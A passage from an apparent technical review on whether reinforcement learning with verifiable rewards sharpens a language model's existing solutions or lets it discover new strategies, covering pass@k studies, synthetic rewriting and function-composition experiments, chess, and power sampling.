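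The AIME curves are more relevant to discovery, but they depend on the judge. A judge distilled from a reasoning model may be more likely to approve long, explicit traces than a base model's terse solutions, which can look incomplete even when they are valid. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and found the same gap whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. That protects against random mistakes by the judge but not against a consistent preference for one style. Their result weakens the first premise for AIME, but much less so for programming.

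### Longer training and other recipes

Most of the zero-RL runs that Yue and colleagues tested were fairly short and covered one subject. NVIDIA's ProRL runs GRPO for much longer on varied tasks, and penalizes drift from a reference model that is periodically reset. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. The developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin.

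Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models. The starting model was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it is not a base model. They compared results problem by problem, because a model can start solving some problems and stop solving others while its total score stays the same. On most of the mathematics tests, they gave the smaller models 8,192 attempts per problem and the 14-billion-parameter models 4,096. They used fewer attempts in other subjects.

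| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers. The 48 gains and 175 losses are therefore good evidence of a narrower range, while the 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance. The starting models also solved nearly all the problems in several benchmarks, which left little room for gains.

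ProRL had trained on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, where results varied by task. The table gives the share of puzzles that the starting model and ProRL each solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Largest number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2% → 10% | 35% → 49% (16,384) |
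| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 100% → 88% (1,024) |

Hard graph colouring is a clear case of sharpening. On puzzles with 20 nodes, the starting model had solved only 41% after 1,024 attempts, so stopping there would have suggested discovery. Boxnet is the best candidate for discovery. ProRL led the starting model by about 14 points at 16 attempts and about 15 at 16,384, so a thousandfold increase in attempts did not narrow the gap. However, Boxnet answers have to follow a strict data format, and part of ProRL's lead may come from following it better. Wu, Xuan and colleagues repaired many formatting errors before scoring, but they still list this as one possible explanation. The other is that training made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately.

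More training does not seem to widen the range indefinitely. NVIDIA reports that ProRL reached a plateau. Its next method, BroRL, samples more solutions per problem. Yue and colleagues tried this on a small scale, raising the number from 8 to 32. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still scored higher.

Results from 2026 suggest that the second premise holds less uniformly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points and a Llama model lost about 15. Whether the range of problems a model can solve widens or narrows therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

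They then located the problems at the edge of what a model could solve, fine-tuned it on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher, and resumed reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, and the models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that they had previously failed in all 256 attempts. These gains came from reinforcement learning with a teacher's help, since the teacher supplied solutions to problems on which the model's own samples gave it nothing to learn from.

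The starting scores in this experiment are also strangely low. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition mathematics, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 at the first attempt. The test settings probably cut its answers short or rejected their format. If so, some of the gains only restore points lost to those settings.

### Solutions that training never samples

There is also a theoretical reason to expect sharpening. RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model learns only from its own current output, so training can't directly reinforce a solution the model never writes.

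Taken literally, this limit rules out no solution, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. If "already in the base model" means only that a solution has a non-zero probability, then no training method could add one.

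What matters is how small the probability is and how far training can raise it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues analyse an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. If $c$ is the chance of a correct solution before the update, the chance afterwards is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. With $\beta=10$, a chance of one in a million becomes 2.2%. The solution was in the base model all along, yet 1,024 attempts would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Calling this sharpening is correct in theory, but for anyone using the model it would be a discovery.

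The idealised update can never lower pass@k, so the losses that researchers observe must come from differences between it and real training. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes these losses to small groups of samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 samples has a 92% chance of containing no correct solution, in which case the problem contributes nothing to the update. Updates from easier problems change the same weights, which can help the model solve the harder problem but may also make its correct solutions even rarer.

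Zhou tested this account by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where all 8 samples from the base model had failed, and using GRPO on the rest. Pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 73.0% with this method, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. These figures need caution because Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, although the two papers describe training runs of different lengths. Independent runs would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so this is not yet a convincing replication.

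Failing to find a solution in many attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't produce one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence). DeepSeek-R1-Zero's millions of training samples could include much rarer solutions than that, though not necessarily to the same problem.

The tests also sample from a narrower range of outputs than training does. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu, Xuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95, so the decoder kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution begins with a token that has a 1% chance at temperature 1, with the other 99% on a single alternative. At temperature 0.6, its chance falls to about 0.05%, and top-p then removes it. A base model could therefore fail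 every attempt in such a test and still find the solution in training at temperature 1.

### Chaining familiar steps

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning can either add solutions or make old ones more likely, depending on how developers set it up. With short length limits, narrow sets of problems and a reward only for the final answer, the easiest way for a model to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has already worked, which they call a "rich-gets-richer" effect. In their earlier work, models trained this way rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts, while models trained with a reward that also credited progress along the way solved many of them.

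On their account, a model discovers new solutions by chaining skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a solution than at producing one. If training leaves room for long traces, a model can learn to try, check and revise several times before it answers. The base model may be able to do each of these steps but almost never chain ten of them together.

Pass@k detects such a change on some problems but not others. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and recognises success perfectly. A trace with up to ten attempts then succeeds 65% of the time. If the base model continues after a failed attempt only 5% of the time, its chance of reaching a tenth attempt after nine failures is about two in a trillion, so the long trace is new. But ten separate samples from the base model also contain a success 65% of the time, so pass@k at large $k$ would show no gain.

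Suppose a problem takes ten consecutive steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Without checking its work, it solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If it catches every error and allows itself five tries at each step, it succeeds in about 16% of attempts. Given 1,024 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is 0.6% without checking and practically 100% with it. The model already had the individual skills in both examples, but combining them lets it solve new problems only in the second. Real gains would be smaller, because a real model would miss some errors.

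Wu, Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that ProRL gained on some puzzles by combining partly reliable steps. A gain at large $k$ is therefore hard to interpret, since it could come from a new strategy or from better use of familiar ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) regards such gains as the clearest practical sign available that a model has found new strategies, but not as proof. A more direct test requires knowing everything the model learned beforehand, as researchers do in experiments with artificial rewriting rules and with chess.

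## New strategies in experiments where all earlier training is known

Nobody can list everything in a large base model's training data. If such a model combines two methods after reinforcement learning, it may have already learned the combination from a web page. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know whether a strategy appeared in the data, and if the tasks are simple enough, a program can check every step of the model's output as well as its final answer. But such tasks lack much of what makes ordinary reasoning hard, so it takes further evidence to show that a result holds for large models.

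### A rewriting game with a token limit

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a world out of rules for rewriting strings of letters. Each of 20 letters expands into any of one to three fixed strings. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. Each of these strings belongs to only one letter, so the reverse move, called a contraction, is unambiguous. The word ndiq contracts to a single letter like this:

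1. Replace nd with q, which gives qiq.
2. Replace iq with s, which gives qs.
3. Replace qs with a.

In pretraining, a transformer saw only random sequences of expansions and contractions, each applying one rule once. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, it received a word made by repeatedly expanding one letter and had to contract the word back to that letter within 256 tokens. It had to write out the whole word before and after every step, which used up the limit quickly. The problems were in five groups of increasing difficulty. In the easiest group, a solution that applies one rule at a time just fits within the limit. In the second group it is one step too long, in the third two steps, and so on.

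The reward was 1 if the solution had the right format, each step started from the word that the previous step had produced, and the last letter was correct, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so a model could earn it with valid or invalid shortcuts.

A valid shortcut is either a macro contraction, which merges two steps that depend on each other (qiq straight to a), or a parallel contraction, which merges two independent steps (ndiq straight to qs). A rewrite that no combination of rules allows, such as qiq to b, is spurious. The pretraining data contained none of these three types.

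The table shows how many of the 16 test problems in each group the model solved before reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per problem | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning used only problems from the first three groups, but the trained model learned to solve problems from groups 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Nearly all the steps in its early successful solutions were single contractions. Macro contractions began to spread at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, the model had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts, since most of the macros in its solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

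This is the clearest case of discovery so far. The pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts across groups 4 and 5, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 10,000. The strategy's origin is also known, because the earlier training data contained no macros for the model to copy.

Still, the pretrained model must already have used some shortcuts, valid or not, because it solved a few problems in groups 2 and 3, where the rule-by-rule route doesn't fit within the token limit. Training also sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so when a shortcut first appeared, each of its tokens was already a fairly likely choice, even though the complete solution had been practically absent. With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems rule by rule, so reinforcement learning may have taught it a shorter method for problems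 it could otherwise have solved slowly.

### Why GRPO suppresses a bad step that sometimes succeeds

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions in the same way but trains the model to imitate only the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, especially on the harder problems. It produced many shortcuts, but most were spurious. GRPO produced fewer spurious steps and more valid shortcuts.

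The advantage formula suggests why. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group are correct. With a reward of 1 or 0, each correct solution has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. If a particular step occurs in $k^{+}$ correct solutions and $k^{-}$ wrong ones, its total advantage is

$$k^{+}\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}-k^{-}\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}=\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^{+}}{n}-\frac{k^{-}}{G-n}\right)$$

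The square root on the right is positive, so the sign depends on the step's share among successes minus its share among failures. Suppose a bad step occurs in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures. Its total is

$$\sqrt{48}\left(\tfrac{2}{4}-\tfrac{9}{12}\right)\approx -1.73$$

GRPO therefore makes the step less likely, even though half of the correct solutions contain it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the 12 failures and trains the model to reproduce all four successes, including the two that contain the bad step.

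This argument makes the two methods look more different than they are. The bad step occurs in 11 of the 16 solutions, or 69%, but in only 50% of the successes. A model that learned to match the successes exactly would therefore use the step less often than before, even without seeing a failure. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods change the model in the same direction. They attribute the difference in practice to rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copying a limited set of successes, mistakes included. The derivation also leaves out clipping and the drift penalty, so it explains whether GRPO makes a step more or less likely, but not the whole course of training.

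### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues generated the pretraining data themselves, so they could also vary how strongly its random sequences favoured contractions over expansions. When the preference was weak, models never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. A stronger preference led to earlier and more frequent shortcuts.

A stronger preference makes contractions more common and also more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers built a dataset with about as many contractions as one of the successful versions, but with fewer of them in a row. The model pretrained on it developed few shortcuts. The shortcuts therefore depended on practice at making several contractions in a row, even though none of that practice skipped a step. This is a controlled example of what the mid-training experiments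 suggested, that earlier data can determine which strategies a reward can produce.

### The same test in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger than their own. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false inputs through gates. The XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false. The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each token did and how to eliminate one gate at a time, then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens and a reward for the final answer.

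The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one step over the limit, 20 that were two steps over, 6 that were three over and 4 that were four over, each within 16 attempts. A program checked every step of these solutions, and none relied on an invalid step.

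Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular strings. The table shows how often it correctly applied four shortcuts, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning examples. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
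| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false. The model never used the fourth, which works differently. The model had therefore learned an operation that also covers a closely related case, but not simplification in general.

This shows that the effect can occur in a pretrained language model. It is weaker evidence that the strategy was new, because Qwen3-4B was probably trained on a lot of text about Boolean algebra. Meaningless tokens hide the names of the gates, but once the model had learned that a token behaves like XOR, it could perhaps use what it had learned about XOR in pretraining. The model also still failed to solve most of the circuits that were three or four steps too long.

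### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Another way to test for new strategies is to teach a model separate skills and then see whether it learns to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 functions that transform strings. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another reverses a string. Applying both in that order turns "tihess" into "sehit". The functions had uninformative names, such as func_16.

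Yuan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it the definition of one function at a time and collected its correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorize what each function did. In a second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways, always with the definitions hidden, and tested them on functions they had left out of that stage.

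| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on a mixture of single functions and pairs gave similar results. On problems with five functions, the trained model's advantage over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at roughly 1,000 attempts. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve, the advantage shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up because they tested problems that those models could mostly solve already.

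Before the second stage, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its failures on three-function problems, for instance by working through only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most failures came from mistakes within a single function.

It is less clear whether the model learned to compose functions or recovered an old ability. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's pretraining may already have supported composition, which is very plausible because nested function calls are common in code. The first stage may even have hidden the ability. It consisted of about 116,000 examples with one function each, and a model trained on them could easily learn to look for only one. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

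A second experiment suggests that the model learned something fairly general. Yuan and colleagues taught a copy of the model the string functions and the basics of Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. They then applied reinforcement learning on string problems alone. When those problems included compositions of functions, accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. Training on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely at Countdown.

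Such transfer has limits. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model can learn the intended strategy through RLVR and still fall back on a brittle alternative outside the training domain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. Their models solved problems with more numbers and with unfamiliar arrangements of operations. The models learned balanced expressions first and continued to struggle with expressions that have most of their operations on the right-hand side.

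### When reinforcement learning fails to combine skills

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and gave the numbers arbitrary labels. The model had to find either the result of a series of operations or, given the result, the starting number. It could work forwards from the start or backwards from the end, and each method suits one type of problem much better than the other.

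The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one method or both, using problems of two to five steps, and then trained it with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO.

| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
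| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

GRPO greatly improved the model's use of a method it had already seen and, when it had seen both methods, taught it which to use. GRPO didn't teach the model a method it hadn't seen. The researchers found a similar pattern when they chained three to five problems together, with each problem after the first using the previous answer. GRPO raised accuracy substantially if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise.

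Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three, which may almost never have earned a reward. Different settings may also have contributed. Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no drift penalty, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a drift penalty, both of which make a model less likely to try something unusual.

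Results on longer chains support the explanation based on rare rewards. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. Supervised training on compositions brought accuracy to about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% and 61%.

A model also seems to need practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each of them, but the gains seldom carried over to problems requiring two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern, and also that training on combined problems improved the separate skills.

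Researchers still disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can take a model that already composes. In experiments on writing programs, Ma and Anand (2026, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*) found that reinforcement learning maintained the compositional ability gained from supervised fine-tuning but added no depth. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, progressed from composing pairs to composing chains of three and four.

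### A proof that easy problems are needed

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning, provided that some training problems are easy. In their task, a model sees the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length. But even a single-layer transformer can follow the chain link by link if it can write intermediate points.

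The direct route isn't the only one that earns the reward. A model could also wander back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time before reaching its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that training nevertheless leads to the direct route. If a fixed share $c$ of the problems start close to the end of the chain, then after a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

every step the model writes is the correct next link with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the length of the chain. This holds from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every problem instead starts at a distance from the end that grows in proportion to $n$, the model stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

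A simplified calculation shows why easy problems matter so much. Suppose each step is correct with probability $p$, and that after one mistake the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. On a problem of $k$ steps, it succeeds with probability

$$p^k+\frac{1-p^k}{2}=\frac{1+p^k}{2}$$

Raising $p$ from 50% to 51% improves success on a two-step problem by about half a percentage point. On a 20-step problem, it improves success by about 0.00002 points, which is far too little to provide a usable training signal. But once training on easy problems has raised $p$ to 95%, a further one-point increase improves success on the 20-step problem by about 4 points, so the long problems become useful for training.

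The proof assumes that the model is already slightly biased towards moving forward along a chain. It therefore shows how a reward can turn a weak tendency into a reliable procedure, but not how the tendency first arises. The proof covers only single-layer linear transformers under idealised training, although Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same behaviour in small experiments that dropped several of these assumptions.

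To see whether easy problems also matter for a real language model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. All the test problems had a complexity of 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on problems of complexity 1 to 10 did far better than the one trained only on problems as complex as those in the test. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that generalisation fails entirely without simple examples, but this overstates the result, because the model trained without them still solves over half of the problems. The result supports the practical advice to include easy problems, but not the theorem's prediction that a model learns almost nothing without them. Training on very simple problems alone failed.

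The theorem fits the other experiments well. In the rewriting game, 60% of the problems used for reinforcement learning could be solved rule by rule, so the model could earn rewards before it had any shortcuts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' chains of at least three problems offered no such early rewards.

### Rare worked solutions in the pretraining data

A model can also improve greatly without any new strategy. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on parity, which means deciding whether a list of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Most training examples gave only the answer, but a small share $p$ also showed the calculation bit by bit.

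The models quickly learned to carry out the calculation, but not to find the answer without it. When sampled at temperature 1, they wrote out the calculation with probability $p$ and then answered correctly. Otherwise they guessed, and were correct half the time. Under greedy decoding, they guessed every time unless $p$ was above about one third, so with 50 bits and $p$ at 25%, accuracy stayed at 50% even after millions of training sequences.

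Reinforcement learning changed this almost at once. In its simplest form, the model trains on its own correct answers. Of all its attempts, a share $p$ are correct calculations and $(1-p)/2$ are lucky guesses, so the share of calculations in the next round is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of writing a calculation double each round, so the share of responses with a calculation rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and then 45.7%. When the share passes one third in the fourth round, greedy decoding switches from guesses to calculations. Its accuracy goes from chance to perfect, and its responses become much longer.

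This is pure sharpening, since the pretraining data contained complete solutions and the model could already write them. It would look like the sudden emergence of reasoning to someone who saw only greedy outputs. Training on successes alone works here because the model doesn't have to combine anything.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a series of linear models, though their proof uses a reward that checks the whole calculation. In their experiments with transformers, GRPO with a reward for the final answer worked too.

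They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on grade-school word problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions, and then applied GRPO. The model quickly matched the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on worked solutions for every problem. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining. The mechanism therefore seems to explain only the first, steep part of the improvement in a real language model.

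### Chess from human games to reinforcement learning

Chess is much richer than these artificial tasks, and researchers can still control what a model learns before reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned the game from self-play alone, so reinforcement learning can create strategies without any human examples. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that this isn't yet practical for reasoning in language, where a randomly initialised model would hardly ever earn a reward. They therefore copied the usual stages of training a language model:

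1. Pretraining on games between people on the website Lichess, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles. The traces listed possible continuations of the game, sampled from a pretrained model, and ended with the correct moves.
3. GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

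The pretraining data excluded all chess games that passed through the starting position of a puzzle used later. The models wrote their reasoning entirely in chess moves.

Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of each legal move before and during reinforcement learning by averaging over 128 traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

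A threshold of 5% is generous. Many chess positions have 30 or more legal moves, so choosing at random would give each one a probability of about 3%. A move with a probability of 4% is below the threshold but would still appear about 40 times in 1,000 attempts, whereas solutions in groups 4 and 5 of the rewriting game almost never appeared.

The change in order is more informative. If training only sharpened the probabilities, by the same amount in every position, it would raise each move's probability to the same power and rescale the results. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, become about 78%, 20% and 2% when squared and rescaled. This never changes the order of the moves, so it can't bring a new one into the top three. Shen and colleagues found that such a rule fitted the actual changes only moderately well, and that the best power varied considerably between positions. Reinforcement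 learning therefore did more than concentrate probability on the moves the model already favored.

The wrong moves help explain why the range of solvable puzzles hardly grew. Accuracy with one attempt rose throughout training. With 16 attempts, it improved for a 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues found with ProRL, a model can lose solutions as well as gain them. After training, the models' reasoning traces included more alternatives but didn't extend further ahead, and the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

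Better pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective. Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted human moves better, almost always ranked higher after a large amount of reinforcement learning (the rank correlation was 0.99 in absolute value). Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster.

Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, comparing checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. This supports applying their conclusions about pretraining to language models, at least small ones. They didn't repeat the move-by-move analysis in mathematics, where there is no short list of legal moves to compare. The evidence that training brings out rare correct choices and strengthens wrong ones therefore comes only from chess.

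## Which choices reinforcement learning changes

In chess, researchers could compare the probability of every legal move before and after training. They can make a similar comparison with language models, which rank all possible next tokens at each position. They can give a base model and its trained version the same unfinished solution and see where the rankings differ. They can also copy some of the trained model's choices into the base model's solutions and measure how much accuracy improves.

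Training might teach a model how to carry out a step when prompted, or to take that step unprompted when the solution needs it, and these experiments help separate the two. A model that can check two lists for overlap, but never does so unprompted, will keep counting items twice. Training could fix that without teaching the model any new mathematics.

### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only made the base model's most probable solutions more probable, a different way of sampling should achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each solution $y$ with probability

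$$\frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\alpha}}$$

where $p(y)$ is the solution's probability under the base model. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose a model has two possible first tokens. The first leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three solutions, which have a probability of 20% each. With $\alpha=2$, lowering the temperature squares the tokens' probabilities, 40% and 60%, so the model picks the second token 69% of the time. Power sampling squares each full solution's probability, which gives 0.16 for the first token and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so the model picks the first token 57% of the time.

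Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible solutions, so Karan and Du approximate the result by rewriting:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep either the old or the new version, by a rule that favours text with a higher probability under the base model.
4. After ten rewrites, go on to the next block.

This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes a cheaper approximation.

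On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning without a checker or any change to the weights. But a low temperature alone provided most of power sampling's gain, and the same base model gained 21 points from random rewards, so it had a lot of accuracy that was easy to recover. Power sampling also beat GRPO on programming problems, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, which lowered one model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

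Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on harder problems, with longer solutions. The table shows accuracy with one attempt.

| Test and base model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
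| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 but not consistently on AIME, where the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The approximation may work less well on long solutions. Zhang and colleagues kept the ten rewrites per block, but their blocks could be 512 tokens long.

Even a perfect power sampler would favour different solutions from reinforcement learning. If the base model gives a wrong solution twice the probability of the right one, power sampling with an exponent of 4 makes it 16 times as probable as the right one, while a reward for correct answers shifts probability towards the right one. The failure on AIME therefore counts against the idea that reinforcement learning merely amplifies what the base model already makes likely, but it doesn't show that the correct solutions were new.

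### Copying the trained model's first choices

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it that they had trained directly with GRPO. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem.

They then built a hybrid that uses both models to write one solution. At each position, it runs both models on the text so far and compares the tokens they rank highest. If these differ, it writes the trained model's token. If they match, it samples a token from the base model as usual.

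An invented example, in which each word counts as one token, shows the procedure. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 20 are divisible by 2 or 3.

| Text so far ends with | Base model's first choice | Trained model's first choice | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | To | Alright | Alright |
| "10 are divisible by 2 and" | 6 | 6 | 6, sampled from the base model |
| "10 + 6 = 16." | So | But | But |
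| "10 + 6 = 16. But" | some | some | some, sampled from the base model |

After "So", the base model would probably have answered 16. After "But", it is likely to raise a problem, and it can do the rest by itself: 6, 12 and 18 are on both lists, so the answer is 13. One borrowed word can change a whole solution because the base model conditions everything it writes afterwards on that word.

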